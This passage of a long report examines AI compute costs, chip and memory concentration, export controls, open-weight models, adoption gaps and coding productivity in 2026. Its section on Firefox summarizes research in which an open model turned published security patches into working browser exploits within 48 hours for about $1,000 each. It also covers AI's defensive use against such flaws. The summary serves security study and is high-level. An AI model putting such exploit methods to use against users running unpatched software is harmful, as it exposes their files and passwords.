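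More efficient models may have contributed to the rise in chip rents. *Какая амортизация GPU?* suggests that old chips stay in demand because better models can do more with them. If so, progress that makes a given capability cheaper also raises the rent of the chips it runs on. Users have still gained, because the price of a given level of performance has fallen several-fold a year, much faster than rents have risen.

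Memory prices have risen even more steeply. The contract price of a common 2 GB memory chip went from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*. The increase affects people who want to run models at home as well as data centres. Nvidia's DGX Spark is a small desktop computer with 128 GB of memory, enough for a model of up to 200 billion parameters, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia DGX Spark now available for $3,999*. Nvidia raised its price to $4,699 in February 2026. Its *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026) attributes the increase to memory supply and confirms that the hardware did not change.

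### How large buyers raise prices for small ones

The companies that develop the leading models rent chips on four- or five-year contracts, often for tens of thousands of chips at a time. SemiAnalysis explains that they renew their older contracts when these expire, so those H100s never return to the market. They also take shorter contracts when they need more capacity. Smaller companies mostly rent for one to three years and compete for the remaining chips.

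Scarcity also lets chip owners ask for longer contracts and more money in advance, and some large providers no longer rent out single servers. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none. A start-up might fail to get any chips even if it could afford the hourly price.

People buying a computer to run models at home compete with data centres for the output of the same memory factories, which affects the price they pay. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that pass data to the processor very quickly. TrendForce, a firm that studies the memory market, says that making it takes considerably more silicon than making the same amount of ordinary memory. It is also more profitable, so Samsung, SK hynix and Micron give it priority. Tom's Hardware notes that the memory in a DGX Spark or an AI laptop comes from silicon that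 these companies could otherwise use for data-centre memory.

The largest buyers can also reserve supply years ahead. Thomas reports in *Micron CEO Expects Memory Shortages to Worsen in 2028* that Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of memory. Expensive memory has also reduced the supply of chips to rent. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, which led some cloud companies to delay or abandon new data centres.

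### When prices might fall

Forecasts of how long the memory shortage will last differ by several years. Micron's chief executive said in November 2026 that supply would be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and that the company had already sold three quarters of its 2027 supply. The chairman of SK Group, which owns SK hynix, expects the shortage to last until 2030. Both companies benefit when customers expect scarcity and sign long contracts, but Micron's advance sales are evidence of demand.

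Independent analysts are more optimistic. In May, TrendForce saw no early end to the shortage (*Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand*, 2026), but by late November it expected prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, or as early as late 2027 if demand is weaker than expected. The consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 (reported in Chiang, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*, 2026). The investment firm GF Securities thinks prices will most likely halve in 2028 (reported in TechRadar, *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*).

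New factories will probably ease memory prices somewhat in 2028, but TrendForce does not expect them to add much output before then. These forecasts are for the contract prices that large companies pay, and retail prices take longer to fall. Cheaper memory would also lower chip rents only indirectly, by making new servers cheaper to build.

### Who can run what in late 2026

The table applies the memory rule to typical hardware, with all models at about 4 bits per weight. The rental costs use Nebius's October prices.

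| Hardware | Model it can run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | About 4 billion parameters (2 GB) | None beyond the phone |
| Laptop with 16 GB of memory | About 14 billion (7 GB) | None beyond the laptop |
| Desktop with an RTX 5090 | About 32 billion (16 GB) | Under $2,500 for the card in 2025 |
| DGX Spark workstation | Up to 200 billion (100 GB) | $4,699 |
| One rented server with 8 H100s | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion (about 336 GB) | $36 an hour |
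| One rented server with 8 B300s | Kimi K3, for a small group | $76 an hour |
| Rented cluster of 64 B300s | Kimi K3, for many users at once | $608 an hour, or $5.3 million a year |

An individual can privately run a model that, judging by its benchmark scores, would have been among the best in the world in 2024. A small company can rent enough hardware to test K3 for a day, but keeping its own copy running is justified only if it uses the model heavily or has a strong need for privacy. Everyone else who wants a model that large has to use a host's copy. They can choose between hosts, which users of a closed model often can't, but they still need a host's permission and have to send it their data.

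## Where does access to AI stay concentrated?

A company that wants to host Kimi K3 for other people has few possible hardware suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips it could use, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and three companies make the memory. Five American companies own most of the AI chips already sold. The leading laboratories also keep some models to themselves or sell them only to customers they choose.

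### Chips and memory

Nvidia's chips provide most of the AI computing power that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia posts 14th straight record quarter a week after Huang's exit* puts the company's data-centre revenue at $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110 per cent from a year earlier.

The biggest alternative to Nvidia's chips is Google's TPU. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their combined computing power equaled that of 2 million Nvidia H100s, twice the total for TPUs shipped in the previous quarter. Google uses many of its TPUs itself and rents out others, so customers who switch from Nvidia to TPUs usually rent from a company that also develops AI models.

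Nvidia and Google both depend on TSMC to make their chips. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the revenue from making chips to other companies' designs at 72.5 per cent. Samsung came second with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 per cent. These figures cover all kinds of chips, including older types that many factories can make, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chips. Demand for AI chips kept TSMC's more advanced production lines fully booked.

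High-bandwidth memory comes from only three companies. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50 per cent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33 per cent and Micron at 18 per cent. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 per cent, so the market has become more even, but no fourth supplier has appeared. China's CXMT now has a tenth of the wider memory market but does not appear in the high-bandwidth ranking.

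Chip designers can't quickly change memory suppliers. The manufacturer develops and tests the memory for a particular AI chip, and a replacement needs new certification and changes to the design. Epoch AI estimates that memory accounts for 63 per cent of an AI chip's component costs, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. It also found that the two bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor.

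### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 5 million H100 chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, and their share had been falling. Epoch AI converts other chips to H100 equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can do per second.

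Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing power, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Ownership became more concentrated over two years in which the price of using a given level of AI fell several-fold a year. The estimates rely on company accounts, analysts' figures and the chips' rated speeds, which can differ from their speeds in practice.

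Most of this computing power does not go to the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each used in December 2025, in H100 equivalents:

| Laboratory | Best estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
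| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These add up to about 6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total in operation at roughly 16 million, so the five laboratories used less than half. The rest probably went to uses such as recommending posts and advertisements, powering smaller developers' models and hosting open-weight models. A start-up can therefore rent chips without going through a leading laboratory, though it will often rent them from one of the five big owners.

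OpenAI and Anthropic also rent almost all their chips. Anthropic is at the frontier, yet it depends on its competitors' willingness to rent to it. It gets most of its computing power from Google and Amazon, which develop competing models. In 2026 it agreed to pay another competitor, SpaceX, up to $15 billion a year for the use of one data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second.

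### The cost of staying at the frontier

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion, or about $433 million every four days.

Anthropic was already spending far more on compute than its smaller Chinese competitors in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion that year on compute for research, training and inference. MiniMax's accounts show $180 million for the first nine months, and Z.ai's show $192 million for the first six. At those rates, the two together would have spent about $624 million over the full year, roughly one eleventh of Anthropic's total. The gap was somewhat smaller if their spending rose towards the end of the year.

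Epoch AI estimates that a data centre whose computers draw one gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, assuming a typical American site filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems. With the building costs spread over the life of the equipment, that comes to about $8.5 billion a year. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025.

The five largest owners of AI chips can pay for construction on this scale. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the capital spending of the largest cloud and data-centre companies at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, enough for four one-gigawatt sites. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) forecast nearly $700 billion for the year, though some of that pays for leases, power contracts and maintenance of existing systems.

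The leading laboratories can also borrow far more than they earn. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the programme, and lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026. MiniMax, which had revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, could hardly have borrowed on that scale.

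### Models that money doesn't buy

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Retraction Watch reported that they contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Mathematicians could read and use the results, but they couldn't pay to have the model work on their own problems.

A developer may hold a model back because it is still testing the model's safety or can't yet serve it to many people. It may also want to use the model before its competitors can, or to stop them from distilling it.

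Some models are available only to selected customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Other customers had to use weaker Claude models. That has changed. Anyone in a country Anthropic serves can now pay for Claude Fable 5.2, and only Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer safeguards, is restricted.

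Most customers lose little under this newer arrangement, because a law firm or a hospital rarely needs what the safeguards block. It matters more to security researchers without the backing of a well-known organisation, who may need the same help as a large security company but find it harder to pass Anthropic's checks, however much they can pay.

AI companies also refuse some customers because of their nationality or location. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, wherever they are based, so a Chinese company may not use its models through a subsidiary in Singapore. The ban is hard to enforce, as the suspected distillation of Claude by Chinese developers shows.

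### Export controls on chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell AI chips above a certain performance level to China. Nvidia responded with weaker chips for the Chinese market, first the H800 and then the H20. When the US government tightened the rules on the H20 in 2025, official sales stopped for a time, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. Nvidia was preparing to sell its more advanced H200 there by April 2026, but in its November sales forecast it still assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China.

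The controls also raise the cost of computing in China by forcing buyers to use less efficient hardware. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt data centre, excluding computers, costs about $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States. But it identifies hardware as the United States' biggest advantage, because the best Chinese AI servers do less computing with the same electricity.

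Smugglers get around some of the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $30,000 for a chip and its share of the server, that would be about 100,000 chips, with 2 per cent of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025. Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, a practice the United States began to restrict in November 2026.

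*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that such controls push activity into channels governments can't see, and that DeepSeek's R1 shows they can't stop developers from building very capable models. Both points are reasonable, but they don't show that the controls have failed. A developer can train one good model with a limited number of chips and still have too few to run many experiments or serve many customers, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. China's share of the world's AI computing power has also fallen, though some of that would have happened anyway because American companies were building so fast.

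### Universities

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* that companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. The most expensive training runs now cost many times what they did in 2021. Companies also own most of the world's AI supercomputers, according to an Epoch AI study of 500 systems, reported in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*

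Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, is more concerned with universities' ability to check companies' claims about the largest models than with their failure to build such models. A group without much computing power can study small models and efficient methods, but it may be unable to reproduce or challenge a claim about a frontier system. Companies often give researchers free cloud computing. Marciniak warns that this can steer research towards topics that suit the provider and leave researchers dependent on the firms they are supposed to evaluate.

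Open weights make it easier for outsiders to check a model. A university that could not have trained DeepSeek-R1 can run it on a rented server, study its internal workings and publish its findings without DeepSeek's permission. It can't do this with GPT-6 or Claude, because their weights aren't public.

### Countries without AI data centres

In a 2024 study cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins found that public cloud companies had data centres in 39 countries, 30 of which had the graphics processors that AI needs. China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions (groups of data centres) with these processors, and all other countries combined had 52.

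The study divides countries by what their data centres can do. "Compute North" countries have chips suited to training models, "Compute South" countries have chips suited mainly to running them, and "Compute Desert" countries have neither. People in a Compute Desert can still use AI over the internet, but they have to send their data abroad, which a hospital or ministry may not be allowed to do. A foreign company or government can also cut off their access.

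Training chips are also spread very unequally among the few countries that have them. The United States hosts about three quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters, and China hosts about 15 per cent. China's share is three times as large as in Epoch AI's ownership figures, partly because the first estimate covers known clusters by location, while the ownership figures cover all the leading AI chips sold, by the buyer's nationality. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models.

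Electricity would limit many other countries even if they had the money and the chips. Epoch AI calculates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that 30 gigawatts of AI data centres would need about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's. Each country could still power a few one-gigawatt sites, enough to host a leading laboratory but not to match the United States.

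### What public computing schemes supply

Several governments provide computing power to researchers and companies that can't afford enough of their own. Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000. India's government said in 2025 that its national AI programme offered about 38,000 chips of various kinds, at a subsidised 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour.

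The United States has announced much larger machines. NVIDIA (2025) named two for the US Department of Energy: Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell chips, and Equinox, with 10,000. The European Commission plans "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

The table compares these schemes with OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100 equivalents in December 2025. It counts a GH200 as one H100 and a Blackwell chip as 2.3. The Indian figure treats every chip as an H100, and the gigafactory figure assumes the chips are Blackwells.

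| Scheme | Status in 2025 | Share of OpenAI's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | running | 0.3% |
| JUPITER, Europe | running | 1.4% |
| National programme, India | running | about 2% |
| One gigafactory, European Union | planned | about 13% |
| Solstice and Equinox, United States | announced | about 15% |

The shares would be about twice as large if the comparison left out the half of OpenAI's computing power that served its customers. But OpenAI's total roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If it quadrupled again in 2026, the two American machines would equal less than 4 per cent of it by the end of the year. The machines also belong to a department with its own scientific and security work, so most university groups will get little time on them. The National AI Research Resource pilot, the American scheme meant for researchers in general, relies partly on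 computing time donated by companies.

The JUPITER and Isambard-AI supercomputers are still large enough to train useful models. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which are similar to the chips in JUPITER. If the work could be spread evenly across the whole machine, JUPITER would finish it in about five days and Isambard-AI in three weeks. Neither is likely to be free for that long, because many research groups share each machine, but a government that wanted a public base model of that quality could reserve the time. Competing with the best closed models would take far more computing.

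### Do open models change who has power?

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue that open release does not change who holds power. They accept that outsiders can examine, reuse and build on an open model. But making an AI system also takes data, human labour to label and correct that data, development software, and a great deal of computing power. Publishing the weights provides none of these, so people who build on an open model still depend on the companies that have them. *Open (for Business)* (2023), an earlier version of the argument, described the necessary resources as "pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).

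Widder, Whittaker and West argue that openness can strengthen the largest companies. Their example is the free software that most developers use to build models. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, and what outsiders build with these tools fits easily into the two companies' own systems. The companies also gain from outsiders' improvements and can cite their openness when they argue against regulation.

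Nvidia's September 2026 agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion strengthens their argument about distribution. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and hosts more than 3 million models, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to every developer's models and that users would not need Nvidia's chips. Huang has since left the company, so others will decide whether to keep that promise.

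Owning the site still gives Nvidia less power than its position in the chip market does. Nvidia could make models harder to find or favour those that run best on its hardware, but people could share their copies on another site. Building another source of advanced chips would take years and many billions of dollars.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) defend open release in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do, while people who have an open model's weights can decide this for their own uses. They can also adapt the model to a neglected language, run it on private data and do research that needs access to its internal workings. A wider range of adapted models also reduces the risk that the same flaw affects everyone. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues concede that open models are unlikely to make the markets for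 computing power and specialised hardware less concentrated.

In a July 2026 letter opposing broad restrictions on open weights, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others argued that open weights encourage competition in chips and cloud services as well as in models, and make it easier to change supplier, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*. Several signatories would profit from wider use of open models, as Widder, Whittaker and West would expect, since Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft rents them out. That doesn't make them wrong about changing supplier. If Moonshot doubled its price for Kimi K3, a customer could move to another host and keep the same model, whereas a Claude customer would have to change models to escape a price rise by Anthropic.

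Given the concession by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Widder, Whittaker and West are right that open release doesn't spread the means of making the next model. But "actually closed" is too strong for a model that thousands of organisations can run, alter and keep against its developer's wishes. Those organisations now depend much less on the company that trained the model, though they still depend almost as much as before on the companies that make and own the chips.

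## Who has gained from cheaper and more open AI?

There is good evidence that more people use AI and build things with it now that it is cheaper and more open. There is much less evidence that more newcomers are succeeding at things that were previously out of their reach.

### Users in rich and poor countries

Microsoft regularly estimates the share of working-age people in each country who used generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code, during a given period. Microsoft (2026) takes anonymous data on the use of its own products and adjusts for differences in devices and internet access. The table combines its 2025 figures with later ones from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* and Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The Global North roughly means the richer countries.

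| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries grew by more than a quarter in percentage points in about a year. The ratio between the two groups hardly changed, because use grew by about a quarter in both. If both keep growing at the same rate, the difference in points will widen until the richer countries run out of new users. That may take a while, since even in the United Arab Emirates, the country with the highest rate, use rose from 70.1 to 73.3 per cent in the latest quarter.

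The true gap is probably somewhat smaller. According to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, Microsoft does not yet count some newer AI services, and a wider measure in its next report should raise China's figure in particular. Microsoft's averages are consistent only if the North has about a fifth of the world's working-age people, too few to include China. China must therefore be in the South, so counting Chinese users better should raise the South's share.

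In the poorest countries, the price of AI is often not the main obstacle. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that the gap in AI use widens sharply where annual output per person is below $20,000, and that fewer than 10 per cent of people use AI in some of the least developed countries. Nearly four billion people lack basics such as electricity, an internet connection or a suitable device, so cheaper AI doesn't help them. Language is another obstacle. Even after adjusting for income and internet access, use is lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text for training models.

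Some of these obstacles can shrink quickly. Microsoft attributes faster adoption in Asia partly to AI's better performance in Asian languages. South Korea, Thailand and Japan advanced most in early 2026, and South Korea's adoption rate rose by almost 15 percentage points in a year. Key4biz's *L’Italia al 26° posto per l’uso dell’AI generativa secondo Microsoft* attributes South Korea's rise to the introduction of AI in schools, workplaces and public services, backed by government investment. The United States, home to most of the leading laboratories, ranks only 21st in AI use.

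*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that open weights are one of the main ways for poorer countries to build their own AI capacity, because few of them have the chips to train models, while small downloadable models can run on ordinary servers. This is plausible, but Microsoft's figures can't test it because they measure whether people use AI, not whose model they use. They also count an occasional user the same as a programmer who works with an agent all day.

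### How much use goes to open models

In late 2025 the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied how often customers choose open models, using data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can send requests to many companies' models (introduced in Nagle, 2025, *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*). According to MIT Sloan's summary, open models reached about 90 per cent of closed models' performance at release, soon made up much of the difference, and cost 87 per cent less to run. Yet closed models processed nearly 80 per cent of the tokens. If the price difference applied to all those tokens, open models received only about 3 per cent of the money.

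Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which customers used a closed model although a better and cheaper open one existed. They estimate that switching in every such case would have cut average prices by more than 70 per cent and, across the whole market, saved customers another $24.8 billion in 2025. The dollar figure is much less certain than the others because they extrapolated from OpenRouter's users to customers who may have very different needs. Wladawsky-Berger notes that Nagle is also the advising chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

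By mid-2026 the shares on OpenRouter had reversed. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, found that open-weight models produced 69.1 per cent of the tokens that could be attributed to either open or closed models. Closed models probably still accounted for most of the spending, because at the 2025 price difference their 30.9 per cent of tokens would make up more than three quarters of it.

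Tunguz, a technology investor, acknowledges that OpenRouter isn't the whole AI economy. Its customers can compare models daily and switch with little effort, so they are more likely than most to choose a cheap one. The data exclude use bought directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and open models that people run on their own computers. The figures are good evidence that developers who can switch easily have moved towards open models, but they don't show open models' share of all AI use.

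Nagle and Yue suggest that customers passed over cheaper models for so long because of the cost of switching, loyalty to familiar brands and poor information about the alternatives. *What comes next with open models*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that public benchmarks miss many of the improvements in closed models, so customers may have had good reason to pay more for them. Amazon's comparison supports this, since Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Claude Opus 5.5 on a public coding test but far worse on Amazon's private software tasks. If benchmarks overstate how good open models are, Nagle and Yue's estimate of how much money customers wasted is too high.

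Even a small difference in quality can justify a large difference in price. Suppose a closed model does a job for $1 and an open one does it for 13 cents. If an engineer who costs $120 an hour needs half an hour to fix each failure, a failure costs $60. The saving of 87 cents disappears if the open model fails 1.5 percentage points more often. For a task where mistakes cost little to fix, such as sorting messages by topic, the open model is the better buy.

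People who never use an open model can still benefit from the competition it creates. Interconnects predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will keep selling integrated products that rivals find hard to copy, but that open models will create more value overall, spread across many more companies.

### Much more code, a little more software

Programming is the best place to look for AI's effects on what people achieve, because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed public records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a less reliable comparison, since many may have been using AI privately.

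The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take a task and work on it alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
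| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

A 180 per cent increase in commits led to only 30 per cent more releases. Interactive agents on their own raised lines of code by 741 per cent and releases by 20 per cent.

The likely bottleneck is the work that people still do after the code exists. Somebody has to review the changes, decide which to accept and prepare a version for users. Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of what AI helped to produce in the previous stage and new human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both have equal weight and start at 1, the output of a stage is:

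output = (½ × AI output^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

Doubling AI output without more human effort raises the result by 21 per cent, and unlimited AI output raises it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are just for illustration, but the example shows why a large increase in code can have such a small effect on releases.

This bottleneck may not last. The developers in the study had adopted their tools by December 2025, and the gains from Anthropic's coding agent jumped when a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, came out near the end of that period. Later models that can review code reliably could take over some of the human work.

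The 30 per cent figure also leaves out people who published their first program with the help of AI, the group that matters most for claims about newcomers. Demirer and colleagues measured each developer's increase relative to their own earlier output, so they had to exclude anyone who had released nothing in the 11 weeks before adopting the tool.

Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more slowly in Google Play, with little change on SourceForge, an older site for sharing software. But total use of new apps in their first three months, judging by ratings and downloads, did not increase on any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The data don't show whether these apps are poor or people need longer to discover them.

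An app with few users can still be useful. A shopkeeper who builds a stock-keeping program for one shop has gained a capability even if nobody else downloads it. Demirer and colleagues also had no data on software that companies build for their own use. The app-store figures are evidence against a wave of newcomers winning large audiences, but many people could still be making small tools for themselves.

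Supply has grown similarly in other markets, with mixed results for newcomers. Research cited by Demirer and colleagues found that language models tripled the number of books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. On a marketplace for stock images, however, the new supply took business from established sellers.

### Beginners and experts

Early studies suggested that AI mainly helps people with less experience. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three field experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large company gave a random selection of their developers an early autocomplete tool. Across 4,867 developers, access to the tool raised the number of completed tasks by an estimated 26 per cent (standard error 10 points), so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 per cent.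 This study and several others from the period found substantial gains for junior staff. But the tools only suggested code or answered questions, and the participants already had jobs in the field.

A larger study, published in *Science*, found the opposite. It used software that recognises AI-written code to examine more than 30 million contributions from about 160,000 developers on GitHub. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that less experienced programmers used AI the most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. If that is right, usage figures are a poor guide to who benefits from AI.

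Demirer and colleagues found that interactive agents produced the largest percentage gains among the least active developers. Commits rose by 217 per cent in the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent in the most active. The most active developers still gained more commits, about 13 a week on top of an average of 20.7, while the least active gained roughly one a week on top of an average of 0.4.

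The study also measures activity rather than skill, so a senior engineer who rarely publishes code would count as inactive, and a keen student might count as very active. It therefore doesn't settle whether agents help beginners more. The smaller studies of agents it cites don't settle this either. Their results range from a 19 per cent loss of productivity among experienced developers in a 2025 randomised trial to gains of 35 to 40 per cent elsewhere.

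Expert software developers may benefit more than beginners as AI agents improve. If AI writes most of the code, developers increasingly contribute by choosing what to build and noticing what is wrong, and beginners are usually worse at both. Beginners may also find it harder to get noticed, because employers learn less about a person from competent-looking work when anyone can produce it. However, a beginner who couldn't make a working program before may value their first one more than an expert values making a tenth one faster.

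### Cheap attacks on Firefox

Attackers can also gain from cheaper and more open AI. In Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox, GLM-5.3 exploited the delay between Mozilla, the browser's developer, publishing a fix and users receiving it. An attacker can study the fix to learn about the flaw, then exploit that flaw against people who still have the old version. This used to take rare expertise and a lot of time.

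*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to produce an attack. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The attacks could have stolen files and passwords from a user who merely visited a prepared web page. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

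That price doesn't cover the preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including early trials and a realistic test environment, which comes to at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. Someone who already had a working set-up could attack another version for about $1,000, but a newcomer would have to build the set-up first. Similarly, the cost of a final training run doesn't include the cost of finding out what to run.

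The study is also better evidence of the model's skill than of what an unskilled person can do with it. The researchers tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with few resources, but they were specialists in testing AI, and no beginners took part. Trials of novices in biology laboratories measure more directly what unskilled people can do with a model. Still, the model diagnosed its own failures and abandoned approaches that didn't work, which is much of what an attacker once needed an expert to do.

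Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, although the team spent about $100,000 on them too. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder.

Closed models had reached a similar ability earlier in the year. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches without human help, and concluded that a lack of expertise was largely no longer an obstacle. But Anthropic chose who could use that model, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.3.

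### What defenders gain

Defenders have used the same kind of ability on a large scale. Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 Firefox security flaws a month through 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to Willison. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* credits an early version of Mythos Preview with finding 271 flaws that were fixed in Firefox 150. One flaw found with AI was 20 years old. In November, OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more flaws and supplied suggested fixes (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026).

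Mozilla thinks using AI to find software flaws could favour defenders in the long run. An attacker needs only a few flaws, while a defender has to find nearly all of them, which used to be too expensive. If AI makes the search cheap enough, the defender can work through the existing flaws until few remain. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) adds that AI covers parts of the browser that earlier automated testing checked poorly.

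In the short run, attackers can learn from every repair, so releasing updates quickly matters more. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Firefox has released updates faster since September. Both Firefox and Chrome now update weekly. Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough, since their attacks took less than two days. Mozilla also plans to space out repairs that an attacker could combine, Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*.

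Ament and colleagues do not say whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, and the answer may differ between large and small projects. Mozilla has a security team and help from two leading laboratories. A volunteer project with public code may have neither, and attackers can read its fixes just as easily as Mozilla's.

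## Will the gap between leaders and followers close?

Developers with small budgets will probably catch up with the leaders eventually on tasks that have a best possible result. The leaders can stay ahead on tasks where a model can always do better, as long as they keep outspending everyone else. Several research groups have reached versions of this conclusion by working out what a training budget buys as technology improves.

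### The access effect and the performance effect

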